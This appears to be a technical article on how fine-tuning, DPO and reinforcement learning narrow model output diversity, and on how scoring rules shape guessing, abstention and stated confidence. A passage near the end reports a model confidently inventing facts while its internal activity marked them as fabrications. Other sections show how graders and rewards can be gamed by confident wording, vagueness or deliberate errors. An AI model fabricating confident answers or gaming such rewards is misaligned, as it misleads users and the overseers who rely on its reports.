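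A model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. During training, the model began to solve some problems that its base version had failed 256 times, but larger losses on other problems hid these gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the largest models.

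### Majority voting

Majority voting can also estimate the mode of the model's distribution over final answers, without further training. Software samples many solutions and outputs the most common final answer. Greedy decoding can give a different answer because it follows only one line of reasoning, while voting adds up the probability of every line of reasoning that leads to the same answer.

The estimate improves with more samples. For the 60/40 problems, A wins a vote of five samples 68 per cent of the time and a vote of 101 samples 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises from 52 per cent for one sample towards 60 per cent, the accuracy of always answering A. Voting helps much more when errors are spread across many different wrong answers. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, one sample is right 30 per cent of the time, but a large enough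 vote is almost always right.

With many samples, majority voting solves the problems where the right answer is the mode, while pass@k counts every problem where the right answer appears at least once. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k because voting can miss correct solutions that a model can produce. But a user who can't check the answers has no way to pick out a rare correct one, so a high pass@256 may be of little use to them.

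Some developers use the majority answer as the training reward when they have no answer key. For the 60/40 problems, a majority vote over many samples nearly always rewards A, even when B is right. With β at 0.1, the optimal odds of A are then 1.5 × e¹⁰, so the model answers A 99.997 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when a program checks the answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that this collapse incurs little penalty when the penalty is applied token by token. The model can earn the reward by changing only the few tokens of its final answer, while its written reasoning stays close to the reference model's.

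## Olmo 3 measured after each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage variety disappears. If the effect on variety depended only on the training loss, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning would each have much the same effect wherever developers used them.

Researchers tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

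The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, programming and questions about values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each version answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6.

### Four measures of variety

The researchers measured how much the 16 answers to a prompt differed in four ways:

1. The distinct-phrase score counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in the answers. It divides this count by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would give, which makes long and short answers comparable.
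2. Semantic distance uses a small separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, so it is 0 if all 16 mean the same thing.
3. Logical distance uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 if the answers all imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they tend to contradict each other.
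4. The Vendi score estimates how many different answers there are. It arranges the similarities from the second measure in a 16-by-16 matrix, divides by 16, finds the eigenvalues λ and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). Sixteen identical answers score 1. Eight copies each of two unrelated answers give two eigenvalues of 1/2 and score 2.

The table gives averages over the tasks for the base model and the two finished models. The averages for logical distance leave out the three programming tasks.

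| Measure | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Semantic distance | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Logical distance | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Vendi score | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The measures differ on how much variety training removed, and the first, the count of distinct phrases, rose. This is probably in part because base models often repeat themselves within a long answer, which lowers their count. Semantic distance and the Vendi score both fell a lot, but they are calculated from the same similarities, so they are not independent evidence. Logical distance fell by only 9 to 16 per cent. The stage-by-stage results below use semantic distance, so they measure how similar the answers became in meaning, not in wording.

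### One loss with opposite effects

The Think line lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4 points in DPO, then regained 4 points in reinforcement learning. The Instruct line lost 38, 23 and 5 points in the same three stages. The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average.

The 38-point loss is misleading because Instruct was not trained directly from the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute began Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model, which had just completed its own supervised fine-tuning, and that starting there raised average benchmark scores by 3.3 points. The table follows the actual order of training, with the base model's variety set at 100.

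| Training step | Starting model | Variety before | Variety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think: supervised fine-tuning | Base | 100 | 38 |
| Think: DPO | Think after fine-tuning | 38 | 34 |
| Think: reinforcement learning | Think after DPO | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct: supervised fine-tuning | Think after fine-tuning | 38 | 62 |
| Instruct: DPO | Instruct after fine-tuning | 62 | 39 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | Instruct after DPO | 39 | 34 |
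| RL-Zero: reinforcement learning | Base | 100 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 62 points of variety in one case and restored 24 in the other, although both used log loss. The Instruct model had more variety than its starting point on 13 of the 15 tasks. We therefore can't predict from the loss alone whether variety will rise or fall, as one would expect, because log loss trains a model to copy the distribution of its examples.

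The stage that caused the largest drop also varied by task within a single line. On CRUXEval, which asks for the output of a short program, the Instruct line lost 9 points in supervised fine-tuning and 63 in DPO. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values, it lost 65 points in supervised fine-tuning and 11 in DPO.

The RL-Zero result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. These models changed little in other ways too, so they had little opportunity to lose variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50 to 61 per cent correctly, compared with 56 for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. The exception was a later RL-Zero version rewarded for code. It solved about 66 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, up from less than 20 for the base model, and its semantic distance on that task rose slightly.

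### The breadth of the examples

The researchers attribute the difference between the two lines to their training data. The Think line was trained on answers from two related teacher models, while the Instruct line's examples came from many sources. A model that copies two similar teachers will have a narrow distribution, so when it reaches DPO, the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what it would usually write, and the pairs have little effect. The Instruct line still had variety for DPO to remove. The researchers also call DPO mode-seeking by construction, but GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis of the KL penalty is evidence against that explanation.

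Instruct's unusual starting point strengthens part of this account, since new examples restored variety that earlier ones had removed. But it doesn't show that breadth was the reason, because Instruct's examples also had no written reasoning, and about 228,000 of them taught the model to use software tools. The number of sources may also overstate how varied the answers were, since the institute replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, according to *Olmo 3*.

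The preference data also differed. In the Think line, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The Instruct line used pairs of that kind and pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, with the worst available answer as the rejected one. It also added synthetic multi-turn conversations, and in chat data the institute limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens. Any of these changes could have made DPO remove more variety. To isolate the effect of breadth, developers would have to train copies of one model on the same prompts and vary only the number of teachers.

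### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Variety can fall without any loss to the user. The model from the previous section solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.3, by geometry with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Two of its answers differ with probability 0.62. If training removes only the wrong answer, the two methods keep their 60/40 split and the probability that two answers differ falls to 0.48. If training then removes geometry, it falls to zero. The first fall, of 0.14, is quality control. Only the second, of 0.48, deprives the user of something useful, because it is narrowing among correct answers.

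On six tasks with automatic checks, the researchers separated the two effects by measuring semantic distance again among only the correct answers. The table includes two of these tasks. IFEval tests whether an answer follows instructions, such as those about format, and MBPP tests whether short programs work.

| Task and answers compared | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all answers | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.196 |
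| IFEval, correct answers | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.187 |
| MBPP, all answers | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| MBPP, correct answers | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.064 |

On IFEval, the fall among correct answers is more than 90 per cent as large as the fall among all answers, so nearly all of the change is real narrowing. This makes sense because an answer can follow a format rule and still say almost anything. On MBPP, the figure is 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, so more of the fall comes from the removal of programs that didn't work. The researchers put real narrowing at 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and below 10 per cent on HumanEval.

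These shares are rough because the base model wrote a working program in only 19 per cent of its attempts at MBPP. Its correct answers therefore come mostly from the easier problems, while the trained models also solved harder ones.

The split can also make overconfidence look like quality control. In the previous section's 60/40 problems, the model can't tell whether A or B is right. If training makes it always answer A, its wrong answers disappear on the problems where A is right, and it has no correct answers left to compare on the problems where B is right. The whole drop in variety then looks like the removal of errors, even though the model now fails every problem where B is right.

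Something similar may have happened on TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions. The Think line lost 79 per cent of its variety, but its accuracy on one try fell from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 tries fell from 28.5 to 19.3 per cent. Majority voting made every version slightly less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

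Voting helps more when a model's answers vary, provided the most common answer is usually right. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Most of that difference arose because Think was already right 93 per cent of the time. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because two versions were both about 49 per cent accurate on them. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and 7 for a Think model prevented from reasoning in writing, whose correct answers were about half as varied.

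Lower variety doesn't necessarily reduce the number of problems a model can solve either. In the institute's own tests, the Think model had lower entropy after DPO than before, yet solved more competition problems at every number of tries up to 32.

### Answers without written reasoning

The researchers made the Think models answer without any written reasoning, to test whether their answers are similar only because the models reason at length and settle on a conclusion first. Accuracy dropped sharply for the finished Think model, from 93 to 75 per cent on GSM8K and from 51 to 20 per cent on geometry problems. But across the 12 tasks other than summarisation, average semantic distance was 0.118 both with and without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning did not restore the lost variety, so the narrowing on these tasks lies in the model's weights rather than in the habit of reasoning first.

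On summarization tasks, by contrast, semantic distance rose from 0.115 to 0.237, about two thirds of the base model's 0.361. But the summaries also became much worse. On one set of news articles, a judging model preferred them to the reference summaries 50 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of poor summaries.

### Why other studies blame different stages

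Early work mostly blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety significantly compared with supervised fine-tuning. That comparison can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models with finished RLHF models, so their results can't separate the stages either. They drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling until both kinds of model used about as many different phrases. On average, the most common ten-token sequence in the RLHF model's answers to a prompt still appeared in 60 per cent of them. Many answers shared whole passages in the same order, with varied text in between. Counts of distinct phrases can miss this kind of similarity, which may help explain why Olmo 3's count rose while its answers became more alike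 in meaning.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shared passages help a model plan a long answer by letting it predict its own later text. They found that the RLHF model's internal state held more information about its upcoming tokens than the base model's did. If they are right, coherence would require some narrowing, though their experiments don't show that a coherent answer needs the same passages every time.

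Studies that measure each stage usually find the largest loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did with Tulu 3's poems. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the older Olmo 2 with a different method. They gave a base model ten of Olmo 2's answers in sequence and measured how improbable the last one was given the others. If the answers follow a pattern, the base model learns it and assigns the last answer a higher probability. They multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible each answer was on its own, so that gibberish would not count as variety.

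| Prompts | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the fall on general instructions and just under two thirds on open-ended requests. The order of the stages matches the Think line of Olmo 3, although Khoriaty and colleagues capped every answer at 100 tokens or fewer and so mainly measured how answers begin. Supervised fine-tuning also worsened results in the sampling tests by Jang and colleagues, though every base model had already failed both tests with five options.

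In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) infers that neither instruction tuning nor RLHF causes the recognisable style of AI writing, which seems to contradict all of this. Mahapatra counts 24 features of style, such as semicolons, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", and divides the frequency of each by its frequency in human-written text. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning had no statistically significant effect on the average ratio.

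The evidence is too weak for that. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and in the small Olmo model it rose from 8 to 105. One feature, the marks that format a line as a heading, accounts for more than four fifths of the 105. When one feature dominates an average over 24 features, even a large change can fail a significance test. One pair also combined two different releases of Mistral.

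Even a firm result would measure how often features appear, not how varied the essays are. A model that wrote the same essay every time, with as many semicolons and headings as human writers use, would have a ratio of 1 for every feature and no variety. Fine-tuning can also make a feature more or less common. In a small test on ten essay topics, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found four em dashes in about 8,200 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in about 9,200 words from the tuned version. An OpenAI model used 14 per thousand words. The paper attributes this contrast to RLHF, but it had no base version of the OpenAI model for comparison.

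## An unknown birthday: guessing, abstaining and the scoring rule

A model can also answer "I don't know", and whether it learns to do so depends on how the grader scores that reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

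Three different dates in three attempts suggest that the model is drawing from a broad distribution. A base model learns that a date usually follows the words "was born on". If it never learned a particular person's birthday, training with log loss leads it to spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Alan Turing proposed using the share of facts seen only once to estimate how much a sample has missed.

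The limit applies only to a model that is calibrated in a weak sense. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it doesn't match the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that language models inevitably give false answers. Later training could remove many of these answers if its rewards favour abstaining when the model is unsure.

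### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for the correct date and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If all 365 dates are equally likely, any guess has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. If one date has a probability of 0.4 per cent and every other date has less, that date is the best answer, even though it is wrong 99.6 per cent of the time. As with the mathematics problems, answering with the mode gives the highest expected score, however improbable the mode is.

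The incentive to guess a birthday is small. Suppose the reference model writes "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks a date evenly. By the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, training lowers the share of abstentions only to 49 per cent when β is 0.1, but to 6 per cent when β is 0.001. Even if the model always guesses, a group of eight attempts contains the right date only 2 per cent of the time, so GRPO would seldom have a correct answer to reinforce. Models probably learn to guess from questions where a guess is more likely to be right. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, so training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds that the model guesses rather than abstains by 12.

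Developers also use test scores to choose between models, and most tests reward guessing in the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

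| Model | Correct | Wrong | No specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each error reverses the ranking.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, and stating t in the question. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

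p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering scores better than abstaining only above that level of confidence. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, and an answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit their formula. The table gives expected scores for four levels of confidence.

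| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | p = 1/365 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Among the possible answers, the most likely one still has the highest expected score. To maximize her expected score, a forecaster should therefore give the mode if its probability exceeds t and abstain otherwise. If she assigns a probability of 0.4 to "10 people", she should answer "10" under a threshold of 0.3 and abstain under a threshold of 0.5, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases.

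Choosing t is harder than working out its consequences. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, which varies by problem, application and user. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99. A patient might reasonably object to the 0.99 threshold, since a diagnosis that is 95 per cent likely to be right is often worth hearing.

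If the threshold is hidden, developers who guess different values will build different models, and none will be best for everyone. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold avoids this problem, even if the value is arbitrary or random, because one model can adjust to any stated value. They would include stated thresholds in established tests, such as those that check software patches, and not only in special tests for false answers, which developers can ignore.

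The three-way scoring also treats all errors alike. A birthday that is one day off gets the same score as one that is six months off, and a biography with one false sentence may score no higher than one that is false throughout.

### Training with a price on errors

Researchers have added similar penalties to reinforcement learning, for example in the Reinforced Hesitation method from *Honesty over Accuracy*. In the earlier mathematics problems, A is right 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Suppose the reference model answers A with probability 0.54, B with 0.36 and "I don't know" with 0.1, and β is 0.1. The optimal model then abstains 0.04 per cent of the time under a right-or-wrong reward, and 98.7 per cent of the time if errors carry a penalty of 3.

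*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead, using multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B replied "I don't know" to 41 per cent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent of the total. About 49 per cent of the total were correct, so roughly five in six of its attempted answers were right. If the model had previously attempted every question, its correct answers fell by about 19 percentage points and its errors by 22. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is at least 0.85 times the value of a correct answer.

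The smaller Granite 3.3 2B did much worse. With a penalty of 0.5 points for abstaining, it answered every question and got 49.1 per cent right. With a penalty of 0.25, it skipped 7 per cent of the questions. Its correct answers fell by 2.7 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4.4. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have answered about 38 per cent of the skipped questions correctly, so its abstentions barely singled out the questions it was likely to get wrong. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it abstained on every question. This is a sensible response to the reward when all the questions seem equally hard, but it leaves the user with no answers.

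On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce errors in that study, because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. The KL penalty can also keep abstention rare, even in the optimal model. If the reference model in the 60/40 example abstains once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal model with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers abstains only about 6 per cent of the time, even though every answer has a negative expected score.

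### How training gets stuck on silence

Training can also make a model abstain too little or too much. In *KARL* (2026), a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. A fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 often made the model abstain so much early in training that it never recovered.

Part of the cause is how GRPO compares attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong and one is an abstention. The abstention then has an advantage of about 2.65 and each error has −0.38. These figures are the same whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In a group without a correct answer, a penalty of any size therefore pushes the model equally hard towards abstaining, and the intended threshold has no effect.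 *KARL* reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining early in training, before it has found the correct answers it might be able to give.

When all eight attempts are abstentions, GRPO has no reward gradient, just as when all eight are wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The KL penalty may not reverse the collapse, because its effect also weakens when the model almost never samples anything except "I don't know". A model may therefore stop learning long before it reaches the policy that is best under the scoring rule.

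Some researchers therefore vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information before answering, sets this reward at 1 minus an estimate of the model's chance of success. If that chance is 0.6, the reward is 0.4 for abstaining and averages 0.6 for answering. For the unknown birthday, the reward for abstaining is 0.997. Answering still has the higher expected reward only when confidence is above 0.5, so this changes the strength of the incentive but not the threshold. The paper also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more than its estimated success rates would justify.

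*CalibraRL* (2026) gives two reasons for such adjustments in models that answer from retrieved documents. Many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8, and the calibration error was 0.318. The models also abstained on some questions they answered correctly in other attempts. A heavier penalty might reduce confident errors but would probably increase needless abstentions.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

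A model trained with a fixed penalty learns a single threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that TruthRL, an earlier method, used only a penalty of 1, while Reinforced Hesitation needed a separate model for each penalty. The paper instead trains one model to follow the target in its instructions, and reports that this largely preserved the model's general abilities and gave calibration competitive with other methods.

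Without such training, how well a model follows a threshold depends heavily on the wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions and told them to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage, which the researchers raised from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Under the wording used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Above that, it abstained on only 34.4 per cent. A model that followed the instruction would abstain on every question at the top threshold, because confidence cannot exceed 100 per cent.

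The researchers rewrote the instruction for Gemma so that abstaining meant choosing a fifth option, a request for help from a better-informed model. The new instruction may be easier to follow, but a request for help is also more attractive than a blank answer, so a model might choose it more often whatever its confidence.

Kalai and colleagues want models to show what they call behavioural calibration. At each threshold, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. They found it unclear whether existing models behave this way.

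### Graders who can't check the answer

The penalty works as intended only if the grader recognises errors. Suppose that the grader passes a share f of wrong answers as correct. The model's chance of being marked right is then p + (1 − p)f, and answering pays whenever this exceeds t, which happens when

p > (t − f)/(1 − f).

With t at 0.75, a grader who misses half of all errors lowers the effective threshold to 0.5. A grader who misses three quarters or more makes every guess worthwhile. A rater who can't look up Kalai's birthday has no basis for marking any plausible date wrong, so f is close to 1 and the penalty almost never applies.

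Automatic graders can have the same weakness. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept a wrong but confident answer. One of the four, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10 on a written rubric, which Kalai and colleagues read as suggesting that "I don't know" could score lower than a "fair" reply containing a false claim. On that reading, a grader could give the made-up birthday a higher score than "I don't know" even if it detected the error.

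Preferences about wording can add to this. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident responses, whether right or wrong, which implies a reward for leaving out "perhaps". Say the replies "30 September" and "perhaps 30 September" are equally likely to be right, but raters choose the plain version 60 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, a model that initially used each version half the time would end up using the plain one 98 per cent of the time, as with "yes" in the question about cars. It would almost stop using "perhaps", even where the word was informative, and its answers would be no more accurate.

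Leng and colleagues' result is direct evidence about reward models but only indirect evidence about people. Raters may have preferred confident answers, but those answers may also have been correct more often in the training comparisons. A reward model could then learn to treat confident wording as a sign of correctness, and reward it even where it isn't one. Either way, the language model has the same incentive to sound confident.

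Another weakness in grading is that a grader that accepts any true statement rewards vague answers. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Suppose a model gives 30 September a probability of 0.1 and autumn 0.8. With t at 0.75, the expected score is −2.6 for the date and 0.2 for the season. Although "Some time during the year" gives the user no information, it is certain to be true and scores 1, the maximum.

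A grader can prevent this by requiring a day and a month, but then "Sometime in autumn" earns no more than "I don't know", even though it is more useful. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give the most useful response that it is at least t confident is correct. That requires the grader to reward precision as well as truth, and their three-way score doesn't reward precision.

A rater who can't check facts therefore tends to reward unjustified precision, while a checker who looks only for false statements rewards vagueness. A model trained with both could learn to give precise answers about obscure facts and vague answers about facts that are easy to check, which is nearly the opposite of what a user needs.

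### Errors and abstentions in the models of 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions without web access. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which sets the threshold for answering at 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44.

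Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026, removes the easiest questions. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how two of these models divide their replies and how they would score under other penalties.

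| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Score at t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a user who would accept an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for a user who wants at least a 40 per cent chance. The last two columns rescore answers that the models gave without being told of those penalties. Fable 5.1 might abstain far more often if it were told that an error loses 9 points.

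Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct. It is about 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 69 per cent for Fable 5.1. Judged by this rate alone, a model can do better by abstaining or being vague, since neither abstentions nor partial answers count as wrong. The lowest rate in September, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have abstained or answered only partially on nearly every question it didn't get right.

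Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a net score of 0.49 on the same benchmark's public questions, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 11 per cent higher than for the earlier Opus 4.8, but the rate of wrong answers was also 6 per cent higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 is the better model at thresholds below about 0.65 and Opus 4.8 is better above that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, reports that it also abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

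A model makes some of these errors despite having internal information that its answer is doubtful. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In a separate analysis, researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. When the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes identified them as fabrications. The transcripts in this analysis came mostly from an early version of Opus 5, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common this is. The descriptions may also be wrong, but if they are right, the model invented facts even though it had information that could have supported an "I don't know".

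## Stated probabilities and hedged sentences as reports of uncertainty

A model that is unsure can also output an answer with an indication of how reliable it is. The forecaster who assigns probability 0.4 to a crowd of 10, 0.35 to 20 and 0.25 to 60 could say "about 26", "between 10 and 60", "10 (40 per cent), 20 (35 per cent) or 60 (25 per cent)", or "10, but I'm only 40 per cent sure". These answers give a listener very different information about her distribution, though all of them sound cautious.

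### Four hedges for the same crowd

"About 26" is the mean of her distribution, so it is the best report under squared error. But most listeners would take it to mean that the crowd was close to 26, even though she gives no probability to any number from 21 to 59. They also couldn't tell from it how unsure she is.

A range shows that she is unsure, but its ends depend on the penalty for missing the truth. Suppose she loses points equal to the range's width, plus k points for each person by which the truth falls outside it. Moving an end outwards lowers her expected loss as long as the probability that the truth lies beyond that end exceeds 1/k. If k is 10, her best range is 10 to 60. If k is 3, it is 10 to 20, which misses the truth a quarter of the time. A listener therefore needs to know how often the range should contain the truth. Even then, "10 to 60" suggests that 40 is plausible, although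 she has ruled it out.

The list with weights gives her whole distribution, and a listener can work out the mean, the median or a range from it. Under a proper scoring rule such as log loss, she does best by stating her real weights. Other scores reward exaggeration. If she earns points equal to the probability she gave to the true number, she averages 0.345 by stating her real weights and 0.4 by stating "10 (100 per cent)". A list can therefore be badly overconfident even when it appears to give her whole distribution.

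A forecast of guest numbers such as "10, but I'm only 40 per cent sure" gives the mode and its probability, but not where the other 60 per cent lies. A caterer who hears it can't tell whether the alternative to 10 guests is 11 or 60.

### A reward for the stated probability

Developers can train a model to give this last kind of hedge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

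p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals p, which leaves p². Since p² is larger for more likely answers, the best policy is to give the most likely answer with its true probability.

The aims of correctness and calibration may conflict. A reward for calibration alone is highest for an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of zero. The reward for correctness has to outweigh that incentive, and whether it does depends on the scoring rule. The table gives expected rewards for the crowd.

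| Answer and stated confidence | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus log loss | Minus squared error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 20, 35% | 0.12 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 60, 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100% | −0.20 | minus infinity | −0.60 |
| 26, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log loss, the deliberate error "26, 0 per cent" has a higher expected reward than every honest answer in this example. An honest answer with a probability of 0.2 averages 0.2 for correctness minus a log loss of 0.50, or about −0.30, while the deliberate error gets 0. An honest answer does better than the deliberate error only if its probability is above about 0.65.

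Damani and colleagues prove a general condition under which a model gains nothing from deliberate errors. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and suppose the model always states its true probability p of being correct. As p rises, the expected reward changes at a rate of λ − d, where d is the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong at that stated probability. For squared error, d is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a λ of 1 is enough to keep the rate from going negative. For log loss, d is log[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a larger λ reduces the problem but can't remove it. With λ at 5, a deliberate error still has a higher expected reward than an honest answer whose probability of being correct is below about 2 per cent.

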